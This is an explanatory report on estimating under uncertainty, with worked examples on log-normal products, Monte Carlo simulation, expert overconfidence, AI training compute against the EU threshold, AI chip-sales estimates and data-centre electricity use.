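The number 1.645 appears because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. A log-normal distribution suits counts, prices and amounts of energy because it has no negative values. The product of independent log-normal factors is also log-normal.

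Suppose an estimate multiplies five independent inputs, each known to within a factor of 2 either way with 90% confidence.

1. Each input has σ = ln 2 ÷ 1.645 = 0.421, and a variance of 0.178.
2. The five variances add up to 0.888, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of √0.888 = 0.942.
3. The product is therefore known to within a factor of e<sup>1.645 × 0.942</sup>, or about 4.7.

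A shortcut gives the same answer. Adding five equal variances multiplies the standard deviation by √5, so the factor is 2<sup>√5</sup> = 4.7. Multiplying the extremes would give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which is right only if the five errors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the product will be wrong by more than a factor of 32 only about one time in 4,000.

The median of the product is the product of the five medians, but the mean is higher. To derive the mean of a log-normal quantity, write y for its logarithm, multiply e<sup>y</sup> by the normal density and integrate. The exponent can be rearranged:

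y − (y − μ)²/2σ² = μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/2σ²

The last term describes another normal curve, centred on μ + σ², whose total area is 1, so the mean is e<sup>μ + σ²/2</sup>. Dividing by the median, e<sup>μ</sup>, leaves e<sup>σ²/2</sup>, which for the five-input product is e<sup>0.444</sup>, or about 1.56. The mean exceeds the median because a total twice the median raises the average more than a total half the median lowers it. An analyst who reports the product of the five medians as the expected total will understate it by 36%.

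This gap comes from the analyst's uncertainty about a single total. It is separate from the gap between the median and the mean energy of chatbot queries, which comes from real differences between queries and would remain even if every query were metered.

Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 and assumes that its successor, the GB300, costs 10–20% more. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives $36,300 to $50,400. Epoch AI assumes the price and the premium are uncorrelated and gets a narrower range of $38,000 to $49,000, which matches the result of the logarithmic method.

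### Monte Carlo simulation

Most working estimates also contain sums, shares that can't exceed 100%, or inputs with oddly shaped distributions. The formulas above don't cover these, but a Monte Carlo simulation does:

1. Write the equation and choose a distribution for each input. For a log-normal input with a 90% interval from L to H, the median is √(L × H) and σ is ln(H ÷ L) ÷ 3.29.
2. Draw one random value for each input. If an input appears in several places in the equation, use the same draw in all of them.
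3. Calculate the total from these values and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 10,000 times.
5. Sort the totals. The 500th and the 9,500th are the ends of the 90% interval, and the median is halfway down the list. The mean is the sum of the totals divided by 10,000.

The toy estimate multiplied the extremes of two ranges, half a billion to two billion queries a day and 0.1 to 1 watt-hour per query, to get 0.02 to 0.73 terawatt-hours a year. If both ranges are 90% intervals of independent log-normal inputs, a simulation gives a 90% interval of about 0.03 to 0.44 terawatt-hours, with a median of 0.12 and a mean of 0.16. The formulas give the same figures, so the example is a useful test of the code.

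With 10,000 runs, the simulated 5th percentile typically lies within about a quarter of a percentage point of the true one. More runs would reduce this noise, but not the uncertainty about how many queries people send.

### Correlated inputs

To draw two correlated log-normal inputs, the analyst first draws two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the inputs:

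first input = median₁ × e<sup>σ₁z₁</sup>

second input = median₂ × e<sup>σ₂(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂)</sup>

In the toy estimate, a correlation of 0.5 widens the range from 0.03–0.44 to 0.02–0.58 terawatt-hours, and a correlation of −0.5 narrows it to 0.04–0.32. A negative correlation is plausible if the analyst calculated energy per query by dividing a company's electricity use by an estimated number of queries. If that number is too high, the energy per query will be too low, and the errors will partly cancel.

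Correlation matters more when there are more inputs. If every pair of inputs in the five-input example has a correlation of 0.5, the product is known only to within a factor of 15 instead of 4.7. Software can draw correlated inputs from a table of their correlations, usually by Cholesky decomposition. For inputs that aren't log-normal, it converts each normal draw to a percentile and takes the value at that percentile in the input's own distribution.

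Analysts rarely have data on how the errors in their inputs are correlated, so it is often easier to model the cause of the correlation. For example, if the electricity estimates for five regions all use the same figure for cooling, the simulation should draw that figure once per run and apply it to all five. Drawing it separately for each region would let errors in the cooling figure cancel across regions, when in reality the same error affects all five.

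### Finding the input that matters most

For a product of independent inputs, each input's share of the variance is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ² values. In the toy estimate, the variances are 0.18 for the number of queries and 0.49 for the energy per query, so energy per query contributes 73%. Learning the exact number of queries would narrow the uncertainty in the total from a factor of 3.8 either way to 3.2, while learning the exact energy per query would narrow it to 2. A researcher with time to improve one input should choose the energy figure.

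In a simulation of a product, the squared correlation between the logarithm of an input and the logarithm of the total gives approximately the same share of the variance. For other kinds of equations, the analyst can fix one input at its median, rerun the simulation and see how far the variance falls. If inputs are correlated, their shares overlap and there is no single correct way to divide them, so it is best to fix them as a group.

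### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

Point estimates can be badly misleading when the inputs are very uncertain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed this for the search for alien life. The paradox is that nobody has detected another civilisation, even though the galaxy has so many stars that a modest chance of intelligent life around each one implies many civilisations. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the length of time a civilisation stays detectable.

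Sandberg and colleagues begin with a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. When they instead drew each factor at random from that range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

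The average number of civilisations in the simulation is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But a few runs with very large numbers pull this average up, and the median is only about 9. The point estimate gave the right mean but a very inaccurate probability that there are no civilisations.

For the Drake equation itself, they chose ranges based on their reading of the science. The resulting estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. The chance that the expected number is below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, was 52%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 38%. When they instead drew each factor at random from earlier researchers' published estimates, the result was similar but weaker, with a 30% chance that we are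 alone in the galaxy.

Critics object mainly to the wide range for the origin of life, for which they see no clear justification. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, citing deep uncertainty about the chemistry. With their ranges, this factor contributes about 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the answer. Critics also point out that the share of planets with life can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit above zero, so extra uncertainty mostly adds very low values, even if it comes from discovering another way that life might begin.

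The width of this range matters a great deal. If the share of habitable planets with life is instead between 1% and 100%, with each order of magnitude equally likely and the other ranges unchanged, the chance that we are alone falls to about 20% for the galaxy and to zero for the observable universe, where even the lowest possible product is above the cutoff. Moving the centre of the range matters much less. Sandberg and colleagues report that raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect.

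The 52% is therefore only as reliable as one debatable input. The argument against point estimates is much stronger, because even a 20% chance is far higher than the chance implied by a point estimate of 100 civilisations. Inputs to estimates about AI are usually uncertain by factors of 2 to 10, so point estimates distort the result less. The mean was 1.56 times the median in the five-input example, but more than 80 million times the median in the alien-life model.

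### What simulation leaves out

A simulation covers only the uncertainty the analyst puts into it. The toy estimate's simulated range of 0.03 to 0.44 terawatt-hours is reasonable for text queries under the assumed inputs, but it is far below the published estimates of AI's total electricity use. More runs wouldn't close the gap, because the equation covers only text queries.

A wrong equation causes the same problem. A projection that ties electricity use to internet traffic can have a carefully simulated range around a figure that is several times too high. The analyst can partly allow for this by blending the results of rival equations, as with rival estimates of a single input, but the blend still leaves out any equation that nobody has thought of.

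The third omission, which is harder to see, is in the input ranges themselves. There is good evidence that people usually make their ranges too narrow, and if the input ranges are too narrow, the output range will be too.

### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only 30–60% of the time, according to the studies reviewed in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). To find out whether expertise helps, McKenzie et al. asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information-technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry, so that each group was expert on one half. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

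*Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating* (Brown, 2019) combined 17 surveys in which business and engineering experts made about 21,000 predictions in their own fields.

| Confidence requested | Intervals that contained the truth | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 90% | 45% | 8 |
| 95% | 31% | 3 |
| 100% | 36% | 3 |

The rows come from different experts and questions, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't mean that asking for more confidence makes people less accurate. No survey did better than 70%. A US defence cost-estimating handbook tells analysts to treat an expert's range as covering 70% of possible outcomes. Brown considers that figure optimistic given these results.

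Overconfidence varies widely, however. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 expert 90% intervals and found significant differences between studies, experts and questions. Findings differ even for the same long-running survey of US economic forecasters. A study of 16,559 forecasts from the survey found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that the forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, though not beyond.

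Published measurements have the same weakness as personal judgements. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* raises a different doubt, about the experiments themselves. If people are judged only on whether 90% of their intervals contain the truth, they can succeed by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, so they have little reason to give honest ranges. The Winkler score can fix this by adding the width of an interval to a penalty for missing, which for 90% intervals is 20 times the distance of the miss. People then score best by giving their true 5th and 95th percentiles. The paper's objection weakens the conclusion that people are irrational, but an analyst who relies on their ranges will face the same misses whatever the cause.

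*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as they would be under a normal distribution. An input can therefore need a wider range than its published error bar.

Ranges from AI models can also be too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models for ranges on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, and their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. The models were small and are now out of date, so the exact figure may not apply to current systems. Widening the intervals according to the models' errors on 500 practice questions brought coverage close to the requested level.

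The effect on an aggregate estimate can be large. The table uses the earlier example of a product of five independent inputs, each with a stated 90% interval of a factor of 2 either way. It assumes unbiased log-normal errors.

| How often the stated intervals contain the truth | True 90% range of each input | True 90% range of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | factor of 2 | factor of 4.7 |
| 70% | factor of 3 | factor of 12 |
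| 45% | factor of 6.7 | factor of 71 |

The last row shows that the quality of the ranges can matter far more than the choice between multiplying extremes and running a simulation. It is not a forecast, because a metered input deserves more trust than a manager's guess.

### Getting better ranges

Feedback helps reduce overconfidence. In one of the studies that Brown combined, software experts gave ranges that were supposed to be 100% certain to contain the truth, but only 10% did. After the experts learned that they were overconfident, the share rose to 50% in the second round and 70% in the third. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials, who judged the probability that statements were true instead of giving intervals. Statements they rated as 90% likely to be true were true 58% of the time, and two minutes of training significantly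 reduced their overconfidence.

The order of the questions matters too. Brown recommends asking for the low and high values before the most likely one, so that the expert doesn't anchor on a best guess. The analyst then asks the expert to suppose that the truth lies outside the range and to explain how that could have happened. Soll, Palley and colleagues find in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to spread out their probabilities to allow for it, so such prompts might be needed.

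Averaging the ends of several experts' ranges is a mistake. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert whose interval is 0 to 1 and another whose interval is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's interval and which both consider unlikely. Blending the two distributions keeps the disagreement visible.

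### False authority or a claim that others can check

Critics of simulated ranges argue that these ranges make guesses look like science. A reader who sees "10,000 simulations" may think of 10,000 observations, even if the inputs are five guesses. The evidence on overconfidence supports this worry. Cooke and colleagues reviewed the judgements of 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom failed a standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. They also report that the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

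An estimate given as a single number depends on the same guesses as one given with a range, but it hides them and gives readers no idea how wrong it could be. Explicit ranges let others dispute the inputs. Critics of the alien-life model could change one range and see how the result moved, and Lumina, a maker of modelling software, rebuilt the model and got 48% instead of 52%. Epoch AI calls its GB200 price range of $33,000 to $42,000 a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of $35,000 to $40,000, which it considers reasonable as a middle-50% range. Readers can redo that step with a log-normal distribution, which would give a 90% interval of about $32,000 to $44,000, slightly wider than Epoch AI's.

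Explicit ranges can also be scored once the truth is known. One miss is weak evidence, but if only five of an analyst's ten independent 90% intervals contain the truth, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow. A well-calibrated analyst would do that badly less than once in 500 sets of ten.

Asking experts for ranges can improve the central estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared two ways of combining experts' judgements on 570 quantities whose true values were known. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as the error from blending their full distributions and taking the median.

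The case for explicit ranges is strongest for totals that someone will eventually measure, such as chip sales or metered electricity. It is weaker for AI's effect on the economy, because no one can observe that effect directly and check the range against it. The analyst can still test some of the inputs, but should present the simulated range as what follows from the stated assumptions, without giving it a 90% probability. In both cases the analyst should publish the equation, the input ranges and the correlations, mark which ranges are guesses, and round the result. For example, a simulated interval of 0.0301 to 0.4425 terawatt-hours should become 0.03 to 0.4.

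## Estimating computing power

Policymakers ask for two kinds of figures about computing power: how much computation went into a particular model, in FLOP, and how fast the world's AI chips can compute, usually in H100-equivalents. Developers can calculate the first figure for their own models, but nobody has a record of the second.

### One model's training compute

One way to estimate training compute uses the size of the model and of its training data:

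training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula works for a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four more FLOP per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, mainly those that compare tokens with one another. In "mixture-of-experts" models, only some of the parameters process each token, so an analyst who enters all of them can overstate the compute several times over.

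The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into training computation.

Meta published enough about its open model Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. According to the company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

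6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time, and the technical report puts utilisation at 38–43%. Meta trained the model in a 16-bit number format, in which an H100's rated speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

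The second result is 16% higher. The chip-hours probably include time that the first formula doesn't count, such as restarts after hardware failures. If the first result is right, average utilisation over all the hours was about 35%.

Outsiders rarely have inputs this good, and using the wrong peak speed can affect the estimate more than the choice of method. An H100 is rated twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, so an analyst who used the 8-bit speed here would get 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Nvidia also advertises speeds for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, and using one of these would double the estimate again.

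### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000, the scale that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports for the largest systems, would take about three days.

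The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers use either method, or another one, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer who reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> and still meet the standard. For any reported estimate between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the permitted error means the model could be above or below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

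The choice of method can also determine whether an estimate exceeds a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If a model's two results differed by 16%, as Llama's do, they could be 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both would be acceptable on accuracy alone, but a developer who knows that the lower figure leaves out relevant work can't honestly call it a best judgement.

This uncertainty matters little for the largest models. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 50 times the threshold. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer's models would pass through the whole uncertain band in less than five months. The uncertainty most affects developers whose models are only now approaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well behind the leaders.

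Deciding what counts as training can be harder than doing the arithmetic. Under the act, training includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with a 405-billion-parameter model, at two FLOP per parameter per token, adds about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 8% of the threshold. An outsider who applies the first formula to the finished model would leave out this computation.

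### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number in four steps:

1. It takes Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing, which excludes most networking equipment, and removes the 1–5% that it attributes to software and cloud services.
2. It splits the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors about each quarter.
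3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price, based on press reports and analysts' figures.
4. It multiplies the number of chips by each model's speed relative to an H100.

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Dividing by $37,000 per chip, near the middle of Epoch AI's price range, gives about 300,000 chips. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 750,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's financial quarter doesn't match the calendar quarter, so Epoch AI assumes constant sales within it and assigns two-thirds of the chips to the last quarter of 2024.

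The prices are the weakest input. Some customers buy a bare chip and others a complete server, which can cost over a third more per chip. Companies such as Dell assemble many of the servers, so Nvidia receives only part of that premium. Epoch AI therefore widens its price ranges. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, it uses $25,000 to $32,000, although reports from late that year put the H100 at $20,000 to $25,000.

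For other companies' chips, Epoch AI has to use whatever evidence exists. Google buys its TPU chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's revenue from Google and divides it by a price built up from manufacturing costs:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at 50%. For the recent TPU v7, Epoch AI's median price is $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. The lower price would imply 50% more chips for the same spending. By contrast, the Chinese designer Cambricon publishes its total unit sales, so Epoch AI only has to subtract a small number of low-powered chips.

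### What an H100-equivalent hides

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's rating as 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so each one counts as about 0.66 of an H100.

Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that the major developers now widely use them. The choice usually makes little difference, because most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 appears to be an exception. Its reported 8-bit speed makes it equivalent to 0.26 of an H100, but its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations per second would make it 0.35. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit rating for its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit rating.

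A rating of arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent. Memory matters especially when chips run finished models, because the chips often wait for data from it. Epoch AI therefore built an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Li uses that index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who used only H100-equivalents to track how many AI agents the world could run would have underestimated the growth.

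The total also counts chips delivered rather than chips in use. Installation can take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. It expects retirements to have little effect because most of the stock is recent. The total leaves out several smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

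### Checks against disclosed figures

Nvidia and Amazon have disclosed totals that outsiders can compare with the estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures for sales outside China up to October 2025, and Amazon gave its figure in February 2026. The table counts Blackwell packages rather than the two dies inside each one.

| Chip | Estimate | Disclosed | Estimate ÷ disclosed |
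|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
| Amazon Trainium2, first published estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 |
| Amazon Trainium2, model based on data centres | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 |

The two Nvidia errors nearly cancel in the chip count, where the estimates total 6.84 million and the disclosures total 7 million. They cancel less in computing power, because a Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 Hopper chips. The estimated total in H100-equivalents is about 7% too low.

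The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks. Huang also said Hopper had earned $100 billion, which implies $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI had attributed about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would have meant 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figures, so the disclosure helped produce the agreement.

For Blackwell, the error is larger than the stated uncertainty. Adding the upper ends of the 90% intervals for every quarter in Epoch AI's sales table gives 2.97 million, just below the 3 million disclosed. The upper end of a 90% interval for the total should be lower still, because the quarterly errors are unlikely to be perfectly correlated. Epoch AI suggests that the Blackwell prices it used may be too high or that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

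Trainium2 was harder to estimate because Amazon doesn't report revenue by chip. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large Amazon sites held about 714,000 and 320,000 chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled up:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips

Epoch AI put the first share at 70–85% and the second, which it calls a rough guess, at 60–90%. The simulation gave a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which includes Amazon's figure. If the site counts are right, the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, close to the highest share the assumptions allow.

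Before the disclosure, however, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, not 1.9 million. In a note in its sales table in early January 2026, it described itself as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. Amazon's announcement a month later showed that this was wrong. The error of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips had little effect on the world total, because it was equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s, or around 5% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had estimated at the time. But it would have had a large effect on an estimate of Amazon's or Anthropic's computing power.

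For individual developers, estimates based on power capacity can also be checked against estimates based on spending. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's newly added capacity matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips, gave 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because annual spending has to be converted into a rate at the end of the year, which is difficult for a company growing so fast.

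### The dispute over Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000, made up of 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the 910C. The broker Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Epoch AI estimated about 800,000, relying mainly on SemiAnalysis because its account was more detailed than the others, which came from brief press reports.

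The two sides may be counting different things. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Huawei imported the main silicon dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and bought foreign high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its controls. If Huawei assembled most of its 2025 chips from these imported parts, both figures could be roughly right. Kessler's figure was also a forecast of capacity made halfway through the year, so later events could have made it out of date.

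Epoch AI converts its estimate of 800,000 chips to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. By the same conversion, the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips would equal about 70,000 H100-equivalents if all were 910Bs and 150,000 if all were 910Cs. Both figures are far below Epoch AI's interval, which therefore implies almost no chance that the Commerce Department is right about total output. Combining the rival estimates would give a wider range.

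The difference matters for at least two decisions about export controls. One is whether to let Nvidia sell China weaker chips such as the H20, whose sales the United States blocked in April 2025. The H20s in Epoch AI's table for the first nine months of 2025 equal about 80,000 H100s in rated speed. That is about 13% of the combined supply from Huawei and H20 sales if Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is right, but 35–53% if Huawei made only 200,000 chips. Blocking the H20 therefore removes a large part of China's supply if Huawei made only 200,000 chips. If Epoch AI is right, Chinese companies have many more Huawei chips to use instead, so the block has less effect while Nvidia still loses the sales.

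Officials must also decide whether to focus on finished chips or on the parts and machines used to make them. If Huawei made 800,000 chips with Chinese parts, the controls on chipmaking equipment have failed to hold production down. If it made 200,000 that way and 600,000 from imported parts, the equipment controls are working better, and the gap was in the controls on dies and memory. Output could then fall once the stockpile of imported parts runs out. Officials can't distinguish these cases from a single production total, so they need separate counts by the origin of the dies and the memory.

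The dispute is minor for the world total, at around 2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a separate Epoch AI project based on customs records puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China, and the US share at 72%. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because Epoch AI's ownership estimates for China exclude smuggled chips.

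### Doubling every seven months or every nine

More than half of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025. Growth continued in 2026, when Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third financial quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The computing power shipped was double that of the previous quarter, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%, because the newer chips are faster.

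Epoch AI's estimate of how fast computing capacity is growing has fallen. In January 2026 it reported growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth of 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. Over two years, the first rate would produce 11-fold growth and the second 6-fold.

Both estimates describe the same quantity, quarterly sales. Epoch AI fitted the January trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter, although it described the result as growth in total capacity. However, the January trend starts in 2022 and the October trend in 2024, so only the January trend includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

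The January data already show the slower rate if one starts in 2024:

| Data and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January estimate, from 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| January data, first quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024, Nvidia and Google only | 5.9-fold | 5 months |
| January data, first quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| October estimate, from 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

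Most of the change therefore comes from the starting date, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown during 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by the end of July 2026.

The January trend has two other weaknesses. The table behind it includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies made up less than 10% of production at that point, but in the table they account for a quarter of the computing power sold from January to March 2024. If they already had substantial sales in 2023, adding them only in 2024 makes growth look faster than it was. The table also covers only part of the last quarter of 2025, which makes growth look slower. Fitting a trend to the complete quarters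 gives about 3.9-fold growth a year, and including the partial quarter lowers it to about 3.4-fold, close to the published figure.

Comparisons with other growth rates need the same care. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 2.3-fold growth a year since 2019 covers only Nvidia and measures all the computing power available from its chips, not the amount it sold each quarter. The three rates cover different periods, and this one also measures a different quantity, so together they don't show that growth sped up and then slowed down, as a reader might conclude.

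## Estimating electricity use

Analysts can estimate data centres' electricity use from the equipment inside them or from the power that developers ask utilities to supply. Estimating it from how people use AI is harder, because no comprehensive statistics on AI use exist and the electricity per task varies widely. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centres' total. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text query.

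Berkeley Lab's model of US data centres is a detailed example of the equipment-based method. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues updated the version the lab had published in December 2024.

### From shipments to installed servers

The calculation begins with the number of servers that companies buy each year, which comes mainly from the market researcher IDC. Two equations turn yearly shipments into the number of servers in use:

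installed servers = last year's installed servers + this year's shipments − this year's retirements

this year's retirements = shipments *L* years ago

Here *L* is the average lifetime. Smith and colleagues use five years for servers with AI chips, so the servers running in 2030 are those shipped from 2026 to 2030. They estimate that US data centres received just over 1.5 million such servers in 2024 and will receive 4.4 million in 2030, and that the installed number will grow from 4.2 million to nearly 19 million over the same period.

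If the lifetime is four years instead of five, the servers shipped in 2026 drop out and about 16 million remain. A shorter lifetime lowers the electricity estimate because Smith and colleagues keep shipments fixed. They think buyers' current orders already reflect how long they expect the machines to last. If operators ordered extra replacements for servers that failed early, the estimate would fall by less.

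### One server through the calculation

A server's rated power is the most it could draw according to the manufacturer's specifications. Actual use is lower, so the model has separate values for working and idle servers:

operating power = rated power × operating fraction

idle power = rated power × idle fraction

average power = utilisation × operating power + (1 − utilisation) × idle power

The example here is a server with four AI chips that answers users' queries in 2030. Its rated power of 6 kilowatts and its operating fraction of 75% are illustrative. Its utilisation of 20% and idle fraction of 20% come from the reference case, Berkeley Lab's central projection.

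1. Operating power is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 kilowatts.
2. Idle power is 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 kilowatts.
3. Average power is 0.20 × 4.5 + 0.80 × 1.2 = 1.86 kilowatts.
4. Over 8,760 hours, the server uses about 16,300 kilowatt-hours.

The server uses slightly more than half of this electricity while idle. Multiplying its rated power by the hours in a year would give 52,600 kilowatt-hours, more than three times the estimated total. The same server would draw 3.84 kilowatts on average if it were used to train models, because Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilisation for training.

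The illustrative server's average power use is close to the average in the model. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 terawatt-hours projected for 2030, or about 357 terawatt-hours. Dividing that by 19 million servers and 8,760 hours gives an average of 2.1 kilowatts per server, including the busier training servers.

### Adding the building

The last step adds cooling and losses in power distribution. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the usual measure:

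PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by the computing equipment

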